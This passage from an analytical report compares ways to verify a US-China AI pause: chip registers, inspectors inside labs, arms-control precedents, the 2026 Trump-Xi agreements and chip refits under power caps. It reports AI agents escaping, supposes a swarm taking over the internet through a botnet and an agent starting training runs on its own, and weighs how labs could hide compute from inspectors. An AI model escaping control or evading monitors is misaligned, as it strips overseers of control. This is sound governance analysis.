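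At declared sites, inspectors would check what the chips are computing, using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and other technical methods. If the technical body could not confirm that the work was legal, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it is computing, so the treaty could start before better monitoring technology exists. This might leave many data centres idle and their customers angry.

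### Two governments with a veto each

The treaty's Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. This requirement matters most for challenge inspections, visits to places where a country may be hiding forbidden work. Once the Council approved one, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such visits a year.

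But China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own soil. The host would also have to approve the individual inspectors. A refusal would raise suspicion but would not prove a violation, because a government might turn inspectors away from a compliant military site to protect other secrets.

The veto also affects the limits. Suppose researchers find a method that needs only 10^23 FLOP to produce a model that used to need 10^24. The head of the technical body could lower the limit tenfold that day if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The country that had more to gain from the new method could withhold its approval until then. Neither government could loosen the limits alone, though.

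The treaty also relies on whistleblowers, because a government can veto an inspection. It would forbid retaliation against them, cancel confidentiality agreements that stop them from reporting violations, and offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. They also expect some people on a secret project to be frightened of what they are building. That seems plausible, but asylum only helps engineers who can leave the country, and their own government could sit in on the interviews.

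### Inspectors inside the companies

Whole-lab inspection would give foreign inspectors access to a company's offices and data centres. Inspectors could question staff and read the company's code, internal messages, work logs and records of chip activity, but could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja compare this to what a company's head of security can see. They think it would be easy to set up, because AI companies already log their experiments and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes.

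Inspectors might begin with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether any are research on more capable models. They could also check how long AI agents work without supervision, how much compute the company devotes to its own use of AI, and whether an agent has started a training run by itself. To enforce a limit on post-training, they could test a model before and after it and read the training data to see which skills the company was trying to improve. Governments could then permit training that makes models safer while restricting training that makes them better at programming.

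These rules are more detailed than Wenger's cap, and they target automated AI research directly. Choussat and Khoja say no new technology is necessary. Most verification research aims to show that a rival's chips are following the rules without revealing what they compute. That is difficult, partly because a state with physical control of its chips could extract their secret keys or fake their workloads. An inspector who can read the code and talk to the person who wrote it does not need to solve that problem.

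The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its work on verification agrees that countries could begin inspecting data centres in person almost immediately. Scher and colleagues expect that developing chips that outsiders can monitor securely from a distance will take another two to five years. Inspectors could do the monitoring until then, but each government would have to let the other see the secrets that these chips are supposed to protect.

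### How much rivals already know

Choussat and Khoja accept this loss because they think it is small. They argue that a country racing ahead would soon lose its secrets to its rival anyway. Employees move between AI companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat. Foreign governments can bribe or threaten insiders, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware.

*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) gives this argument some support. Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US government commission that China had recruited AI researchers through rewards and coercion. Lohn added that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips, and that the leading American developers had accused China of using their models' outputs to train copies, a practice known as distillation.

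None of this amounts to reading a company's internal records. Distillation copies how a model answers, but not the methods its developer used to train it. In April 2026 Lohn pointed out that Anthropic had not made its Mythos model available for testing, so China would have to steal it to find out what the model could do. He also described China's motives for theft as mixed, since its government wants to promote domestic technology. Chinese models have usually been about half a year behind American ones, but this gap doesn't show how much leaks, because China might be behind for lack of either secrets or chips.

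Inspectors would also learn things that a thief might miss. Lohn argues that stolen blueprints are less useful than the knowledge needed to make them work, and an inspector could ask an engineer for that knowledge. AI companies also know of thousands of unfixed software vulnerabilities, which a foreign intelligence service could use to attack hospitals or power grids. A government would surely put records of these vulnerabilities off limits, but a company could then hide forbidden research among them.

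During a pause, the secrets would be less valuable because neither country could legally use them to build a better model. Their value would return as soon as the pause ended or one side decided to cheat.

### What American and Soviet inspectors could see

Choussat and Khoja cite as a precedent the end of the Cold War, when American and Russian inspectors entered each other's military bases and counted warheads by hand. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Over 60 days in the summer of 1988, American teams carried out 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A team named the site it wanted to inspect only after arriving in the country. The hosts then had nine hours to take it there, and it could stay for up to 24 hours.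 The teams counted and measured missiles and compared the results with each side's declared lists.

The rules for missile factories were tighter. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the arrangement at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals. The factory there had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, which was legal but looked similar. Up to 30 Americans could live beside the factory for as long as 13 years. They had no right to enter it, but they could patrol its perimeter and stop any railcar large enough to carry a banned missile. They weighed and scanned the railcars, and eight times a year they could open a missile's canister. They could tell the missiles apart partly by the second stage, which was 20 centimetres longer on the SS-25.

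This arrangement worked because a missile has a known size and has to leave through a gate. It also let the Americans count missiles without learning how to build them. A training method is harder to monitor because it has no physical size and a researcher can memorise it and leave. Inspecting a whole lab would be more like letting Soviet engineers into the offices where Americans designed their missiles. The proposal by Scher and colleagues is closer to the precedent because its inspectors would mostly check hardware, though they would also read the training code for runs in the permitted band.

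The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 went further by having rivals share sensitive technical information. Both countries agreed not to encrypt the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and to exchange recordings of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. This gave each side evidence of how well the other's missiles performed. But START gave inspectors little access beyond declared sites. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) reports that the treaty listed just three suspect sites in each country for inspection. The 20 challenge inspections a year that Scher and colleagues propose would be far more intrusive.

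The later history of these treaties is less encouraging. Inspection rights under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019) reports that American intelligence believed Russia had developed a banned missile through two sets of tests. Russia was believed to have tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then at short range from a mobile launcher, which was also legal. An AI developer might similarly train several models just below the limit and combine them.

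In 2022, Russia also refused to resume inspections under New START, START's successor, after a break during the pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* notes that the United States detected no large Russian build-up afterwards but could no longer confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. The Americans' earlier findings stayed useful because missiles remain in service for years. If China or the United States expelled the inspectors from its AI companies, the inspectors' findings could be out of date within months.

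### Who would let the inspectors in

The United States has already required private companies to admit foreign inspectors. The law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention makes it illegal to wilfully refuse entry for an authorised inspection. But the U.S. Code's *National security exception* (2019) allows the president to deny a request to inspect any U.S. facility if the inspection may threaten national security. A similar exception in an AI treaty would let the president keep inspectors out of the laboratory that China most wanted to see, and China would presumably insist on the same right.

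American companies have the better models, so they would have more to lose from an exchange of inspectors. Lohn urged Congress to make AI developers prove they can protect their technology before they receive public support, but whole-lab inspection would require Congress to do almost the opposite. China has never joined a treaty limiting its strategic nuclear weapons, so it has no experience of inspections like those Americans and Russians carried out for decades.

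Military projects are even harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues would include military and intelligence data centres, but with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners. They admit that other countries may find this unfair. Choussat and Khoja would send inspectors into AI companies, but a government could avoid them by moving its best researchers to a military laboratory. They would look for hidden projects by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips at known sites, and by checking satellite pictures and electricity use. These checks might show that the laboratory had 50,000 chips, but not what it was doing with them.

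### What a company could keep out of sight

Inspectors who read a company's logs depend on the company to record everything. They could compare the logs with the power its chips use, which would expose a large unrecorded job, but a small one would be easier to hide. A company with 500,000 H100-equivalents that kept 2% of them out of the logs would have 10,000 for secret work, enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit within days.

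Ideas are easier to hide than computing. Two researchers could discuss a new method on a walk and test it at a start-up that no inspector visits. Forbidden work can also look like permitted work. A team training a model to resist manipulation might discover a more efficient way to train models in general, and the inspectors would have to decide whether the discovery was an accident.

The inspectors would also have far too many records to read, so Choussat and Khoja suggest searching them with AI agents, either the company's own or outside ones that the inspectors trust. The company's agents are an odd choice, because the company trained them and would benefit if they missed something. Outside agents would be better, but Washington and Beijing would have to find a model that both trusted.

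| | Scher and colleagues | Choussat and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| What is limited | Training runs above 10^24 FLOP, large changes to older models, and some research | Whatever the governments choose, such as automated AI research or post-training |
| What inspectors check | Groups of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, and the code and data for runs above 10^22 FLOP | Logs, code, messages and compute records at AI companies |
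| What each side must trust | That the other has registered its chips, will not veto inspections and is honest about military sites | That the logs are complete and that no important research happens elsewhere |

The two governments could combine these designs. A register would show where the chips were, and inspectors inside the companies would see what researchers were doing with them. Scher and colleagues propose placing American and Chinese auditors in some high-risk organisations, including former AI research companies. Military sites would remain the biggest gap, but a government that refused to let foreigners inside might still agree to limit the number of AI chips there. If both sides accepted a starting count, inspectors could check deliveries at the gate, as the Americans checked railcars at Votkinsk.

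## The case that no deal would hold, and what the two governments have done

Capping construction and sending in inspectors both depend on the United States and China reaching an agreement that each can check. Supporters of the third position, some of whom take the dangers of AI very seriously, doubt that any such agreement would last. They worry that a pause would hold back whichever country kept to it and let the other take the lead.

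### Why a pause might be impossible to enforce

Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, bases most of the case that no deal would hold on Anthropic's June report. The company wants the world to have the option of pausing, but it acknowledges several obstacles. Developers could hide a training run. Finding the chips, electricity and programmers used to train a forbidden model would prove very little, because they can also serve customers. The reward for cheating is also unusually large, since a developer that carried on while the rest stopped "could inherit the lead".

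Anthropic thinks that even detecting a violation is much harder for AI than for other technologies, and that verifying that the other side has stopped is harder still. Because finding no violation doesn't prove compliance, an agreement could fail even if both sides meant to keep it. Suppose American intelligence has looked for a secret Chinese project and found nothing. There may be no project, or China may have hidden it well. A cautious president might then approve a small secret project as insurance, and Chinese leaders, facing the same uncertainty, might do the same. Better monitoring would help only if each government could be fairly sure that it would detect a secret project if one existed.

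Anthropic also points out that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to develop the equipment and trust they needed, and that AI developers don't have decades. Its example is the INF Treaty. Inspectors started work the summer after it was signed, but by then the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating limits on their arsenals since 1969 and photographing each other's missile sites from orbit for even longer. The United States and China have no comparable history with AI.

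Goldstein adds that a pause would need the cooperation of the companies that design and make the chips, above all Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. He sees this as an obstacle, though Wenger sees the same chokepoints as an advantage. Goldstein supports the point with a sentence from Anthropic about compute setting the pace of progress, but that sentence describes a future in which AI builds its own successors and is not about enforcing a pause.

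The last obstacle Goldstein raises is China. He thinks that the American lead rests mainly on better access to compute, that Beijing is determined to erase that lead, and that China's interest in safeguards is largely a way to reduce it. He offers little evidence about Beijing's motives. He still calls a collective attempt to control the technology worthwhile, though unlikely to succeed.

Others go further and say that the United States should concentrate on staying ahead. Bessent took this view in September, and Anthropic had argued something close to it in May, a few weeks before its June report on pausing. The company wrote that democracies had to lead in AI and already had a large advantage in compute, so their main task was to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Wanting a lead is compatible with wanting the option to pause, as long as everyone can verify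 the pause. Anthropic warned in the June report that a slowdown without verification might just let the least cautious developers catch up, which could leave everyone less safe.

Anthropic says it could stop AI development on its own immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was in front. A credible joint pause would need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty proposes some of these rules, but they depend on two governments that can each veto the other.

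These arguments are stronger against a ban on small training runs than against a ban on very large ones, which are harder to hide. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which nobody could reliably detect from a distance, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on conducting them.

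### Slowing down from a protected lead

Dario Amodei shares much of this distrust of Beijing but still wants to slow AI development. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within two days. He wants to act now because OpenAI's agents escaped in July and because, he says, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer by helping to build the next generation of AI. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

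Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers of powerful models from the weak ones available. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use it to make models safe. Training would continue, but companies would take longer to test and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

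His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

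In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so they would need government support. The third step would be coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". According to The New Indian Express, Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped long-range missiles in the 1970s.

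The essay's terms for China are much less friendly. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists them: sell it no advanced AI chips, crack down on chip smuggling, and stop its companies from distilling American models without permission. Democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible". Amodei expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. Presumably, a slowdown would use up some of that lead, so the United States needs a bigger one before slowing down. A larger lead would also leave more time to react if China cheated. Even so, The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that Amodei told CBS his "toughest dilemma" would come if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

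An obvious objection is that Amodei wants China's help while trying to hold China back. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, from Beijing's side, what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington restricts China's access to compute. The Cold War is a partial counterexample, since Western governments kept up an embargo on advanced technology for the Soviet bloc throughout the SALT years and the talks still produced agreements. But SALT fixed a rough balance between the two arsenals. Under Amodei's plan, China would accept limits while it was behind and falling further behind, and it would be much harder to persuade Beijing to agree to that.

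The New Indian Express objects to the comparison with SALT on different grounds. Satellites can count missiles, but measuring a rate of self-improvement would require what the newspaper calls "a speedometer nobody has built". Amodei concedes that developers might get around limits on inputs such as compute. His own first step, evaluators inside a company, may come closest to providing that measurement, because they could see how quickly the company's models were improving. An agreement with China would require evaluators inside Chinese companies too.

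### What Amodei added in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Under the speed limit, a developer might wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

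On China, Amodei's second essay mostly repeats the first. He argues that the United States should seek coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also praises the White House for agreeing to an incident hotline with Beijing.

He is blunter about a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His position differs from the company's June report, which offered to pause under certain conditions.

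If a pause is infeasible because nobody can check compliance, better inspections and monitoring equipment could make it feasible, but they would not answer the objection that a pause is undesirable. That objection rests partly on the claim that AI can be built safely, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism more than he argues for it.

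### May: an agreement to hold talks

Neither government proposed a pause in 2026, so their actions that year cannot settle whether one would hold. Those actions do show how much each was willing to promise, and whether either was willing to let the other check that it kept its promises.

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo spoke of promoting the technology as well as improving its governance. He announced no limits on AI and no exchange of information about models, so the only thing to verify was whether the talks took place.

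An account from China's Fudan University (2026) credits the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue" and calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. It also notes that strategic competition in advanced technology was intensifying. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* brought together several outside specialists, who were more guarded, and summed up the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

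On 21 July Reuters reported that the talks would probably take place in September, shortly before Xi was due in Washington. They would be the two governments' first talks on AI since Trump returned to office, although officials under Joe Biden had held a round in 2024. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators treated the plan as a sign of American weakness. They said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, after China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks, and thought this would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

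### September: two hostile answers to Amodei

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers and called the effort a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He argued that "whoever wins AI wins". A president who believes that has no reason to want a pause, however good the inspectors are, unless he also believes that winning could be a disaster.

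The reaction from China was also hostile, but it came from several people speaking for different institutions and about different things. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, covers most of them. It also quotes China's Commerce Ministry, but the ministry's statement, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), came out three days before the essay and answered three American security agencies, which had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

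| Date | Who spoke | About what | What they said | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Commerce Ministry spokesperson | The accusation of distillation | The charge had no basis in fact or law. China was willing to discuss AI as an equal, but would retaliate if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress its companies. | China's Ministry of Commerce |
| 13 September | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Foreign AI in general | Unnamed countries could now find software flaws at scale, which put Chinese infrastructure at risk. | KPBS |
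| 13 September | *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper | Amodei's essay | It was a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. | The Straits Times |
| 14 September | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry spokesman | Amodei's essay, in reply to a question | Fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the governance of AI. | KPBS |

In these reported remarks, none of the four rejected a slowdown as such. Guo and the *Global Times* objected to the terms on which Amodei wanted one, and the newspaper argued that shutting China out would increase a risk he himself fears, that of losing control of AI. Chen, who runs a security service, described American models in his essay as a danger to China. A government that believes this has some reason to want limits on American AI, but also a reason to build its own.

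The *Global Times* also interviewed three Chinese experts for an article that People's Daily republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, said companies gain political importance and market value when people see their technology as decisive for civilisation. Liu still thought people should take the long-term risks seriously.

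The newspaper that chose the article's contents had just run an editorial against the essay, so the article is a poor guide to what Chinese researchers think in general. Still, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had raised a similar suspicion in June, noting that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing only days before it asked the world to consider a pause. Many people in Silicon Valley were just as cynical about the company's motives.

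Goldstein suspects that China talks about safety in order to slow America down, and Chinese commentators suspect Americans of trying to do the same to China. If each government sees the other's safety proposals as a trick, even a sincere offer may fail unless it includes something the other side can check.

### The September summit: a dialogue and a channel for incidents

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the visit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports Xi as saying at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". This statement neither accepts nor rejects a slowdown. The claim that China refuses to slow down came mainly from Trump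 and Bessent, who had their own reasons for making it, but Xi did not publicly offer to slow down either.

The summit produced two promises on AI, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026): a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. The next exchange was due by November. The presidents also agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred "super intelligence", or SI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the Chinese statement confirmed the channel and a November dialogue but was one page long and gave few details.

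The two governments did not agree to limit training, data centres or research, and neither gained any right to inspect the other. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026), the White House did not explain how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or which incidents would count. Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides were discussing AI agents that get out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

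Those are sensible subjects for a hotline. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an act of war. Both governments would benefit from that call, so neither needs inspectors to make the other use the hotline. But a government might keep quiet about an incident that embarrassed it, and nothing in the published terms would expose the omission.

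The channel might eventually be useful for a pause as well. SALT had a permanent commission in which Americans and Soviets raised complaints about each other's compliance. If American officials ever wanted to ask about the row of cooling units beside a Chinese warehouse, it would help if they already knew their Chinese counterparts. Unlike the SALT commission, however, the AI channel has no written limits for the two sides to argue over.

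As Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI, because a country in the lead doesn't open up to its rival. The second remark was probably the more discouraging for inspections, since even a president willing to slow down would need a reason to let Chinese inspectors into American laboratories.

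### November: human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about AI in war. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions of it. One is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and the other is that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

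The first rule could require a person to approve each target that a drone picks, while the second would allow a general to approve an offensive and leave every later decision to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same doubt and notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting did not mention limits on military systems. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That statement covers military AI only by implication.

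VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and it is hard to see how either could. A satellite can't show whether an officer chose a target or just approved a machine's choice, and even an inspector in the command post might not be able to tell. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the principle, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserved certain decisions for people.

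The pledge may still be worth something. Generals in both countries presumably want to keep control of their own forces, so each side has a reason to comply even without monitoring. The same was true of the earlier understanding, reached by Biden and Xi in November 2024, that people and not AI should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers a much wider range of operations. Because each military may already prefer to do what the pledge commits it to, the pledge is weak evidence of how either government would behave under a pause, which would require both to give up something they want.

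Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to stay ahead in the race for better AI. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

Trump's language had softened a little since September. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. In Shenzhen, though, he had also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements might be consistent if he meant that each country should write its own rules.

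The Korea Times had taken the November deadline for the promised dialogue to refer to the Shenzhen meeting. The presidents did discuss AI there, but the accounts by Bessent and Xinhua describe what the leaders said to each other, not a separate session where officials worked through the risks.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they left out | Provision for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
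| Beijing, May | To hold government talks on AI | Any limit on AI | None |
| Washington, September | A continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents | Which incidents count and who runs the channel | None |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Written terms and a definition of involvement | None |

Over six months, the two governments' promises became more specific, from a plan to hold talks to a rule about conduct, but the arrangements for checking them never began. This supports the sceptics' prediction about what the governments would agree to. It is weaker evidence for the sceptics' claim that an agreement would fail, because neither government has tried to write one that the other could verify.

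### Safety in parallel

If Washington and Beijing won't accept checks, each could still make its own AI safer. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this "AI safety in parallel". Each government would regulate its own developers for its own reasons, and the two would share some of what they learned about the risks. Neither would have to trust the other to keep an agreement.

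The approach suits dangers that a country faces mainly from its own AI. China would want to stop a Chinese company's agents from escaping into Chinese networks whether or not the United States did anything similar. Sharing a description of how such an escape happened would have little downside and might prevent another. Officials could use the incident channel for these technical lessons as well as for emergencies.

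Some American measures already fit the pattern. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators without waiting for its Chinese competitors. According to Amodei, a White House document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, has encouraged similar steps across the industry. His proposed legislation would bind American developers while talks with China continued separately.

It would do much less to slow the race. Safety measures that take little time are easy to adopt alone, but a long delay is harder. If the American lead is about six months, a single 90-day wait before using a stronger model in research could use up to half of it. The loss might be smaller, since a company could do other useful work in the meantime, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to copy. Trump puts the lead at a year or more, in which case the wait would use a smaller share of it. Still,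 a government that had to repeat the delay with each new generation of models would sooner or later want to know whether its rival was waiting too.

Evaluators inside the companies might then be able to help, because they would have learned what a developer's records look like, how quickly its models improve and where someone could hide forbidden work. But Beijing would have little reason to believe evaluators invited by Anthropic, and Washington would be just as doubtful of a team that answered to the Chinese government. To reassure each other, the two countries would have to exchange evaluators, which is close to what Choussat and Khoja propose and what Trump ruled out when he said he was not looking to open up.

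## Replacing chips inside buildings that are already known

With Trump unwilling to open American laboratories, limits that outsiders can check look more attractive, and the simplest is a freeze on new data centres. But the freeze applies only to buildings and their power supply, so operators can still replace old chips with better ones. Nvidia advertises its newest system, Vera Rubin, as a way for customers to expand AI training "within their existing energy footprint", and a freeze on power would not stop them from doing this.

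### How operators replace chips, and how often

Developers stop using a chip to train their largest models within a few years. For five chip designs, Epoch AI measured the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The median was 3.9 years, and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers could replace most of their training hardware once during a four-year pause.

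The old chips usually stay in use. Fortune (2025) cites analysts who say that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, at full utilisation. For inference, a large number of older chips can often do the same work as a few new ones. As long as an operator can get more buildings and power, it has little reason to discard working chips.

A limit on power would give a company a reason to replace its older chips. The blogger Sean Goedecke gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which supposedly draws twice as much power as the older A100 but does five times as much work, so a company that is short of electricity should spend all of it on B100s and discard its A100s. The limit would therefore speed up the chip replacement that undermines it.

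How hard it is to replace chips depends on what the building held before. Nvidia's Vera Rubin uses the same rack as the company's previous generation, Blackwell, and accepts cooling water at 45°C, according to Glenn Lockwood, a specialist in high-performance computing. A hall full of Blackwell chips already has liquid cooling and the right layout. The trade site Hashrate Index reports that technicians can assemble a Rubin rack in about two hours, down from about two days.

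Replacing H100s is harder because most H100 servers are air-cooled and their racks draw a few tens of kilowatts. A Rubin rack draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, is entirely liquid-cooled and weighs about 1.8 tonnes. The operator would have to install pipes and heavier power cables, and perhaps strengthen the floor. The operator would also need new network cards and switches, or the faster chips would spend much of their time waiting for data.

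Chip supply is not a major obstacle to refitting a single site. A 100-megawatt refit needs about 40,000 Rubin chips, and the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Refitting a whole country would be slower, because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips and three companies make most of their high-bandwidth memory, and it would also be expensive. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had a capital cost of $35.8 billion at 946 megawatts, or about $3.8 billion per 100 megawatts, although a refit would avoid the cost of the building and its power connection.

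### A 100-megawatt site, filled twice

Suppose an agreement fixes a site's power at 100 megawatts. The site starts with H100s, which came out in 2022, and the operator replaces them with Rubin chips in 2026.

A chip's speed depends on the number format. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 is less precise but roughly doubles the speed. Manufacturers also quote "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip some of the work. The figures here are "dense" speeds, which assume that it skips none.

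Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and just under 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. A data centre must also power servers, networking and cooling. Colossus 1 opened with about 100,000 H100s, and *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives its power as 140 megawatts. That is 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so 100 megawatts would support about 71,000 H100s. Nvidia's published specification for a complete 100-megawatt Rubin site has 40,000 chips.

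| | H100 | Rubin | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power per chip | 1.4 kW | 2.5 kW | 1.8 |
| Chips in 100 MW | 71,000 | 40,000 | 0.56 |
| Speed per chip, 8-bit (FLOP per second) | 2.0 × 10^15 | 17.5 × 10^15 | 8.8 |
| **Speed of the site, 8-bit** | **1.4 × 10^20** | **7.0 × 10^20** | **5.0** |
| Speed of the site, 16-bit | 0.7 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 2.3 |

The refit makes the site five times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic without increasing its power use. If the chips achieve 30% of top speed, the original site would need about four and a half months to match the computation used to train Grok 4, and the refitted site about four weeks.

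The multiple of five is probably somewhat too high. Nvidia's specification allows 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin chip for the whole site, but a rack of 72 chips drawing 230 kilowatts uses 3.2 kilowatts per chip before any cooling. If cooling and other overheads add a fifth, the site can power only about 26,000 Rubin chips, and the multiple falls to 3.2. The H100 figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the chips' share of a data centre's power at about 40%. At that share, 100 megawatts would support only 57,000 H100s, and the multiple would rise to about six.

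The choice of number format matters as much as these assumptions. Developers who still needed 16-bit arithmetic would speed up the site by a factor of only 2.3. Those who could train in 4 bits, which Rubin supports and the H100 does not, would double the site's speed again, to ten times that of the H100s in 8 bits. Further gains of this kind would be limited, because the numbers cannot shrink much below 4 bits.

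### Four years at the current trend

A single pair of chips might be unrepresentative, so the longer trend is a useful check. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) has the rate in its title, and the group repeated it in November 2026. Over four years it gives:

**1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 3.8**

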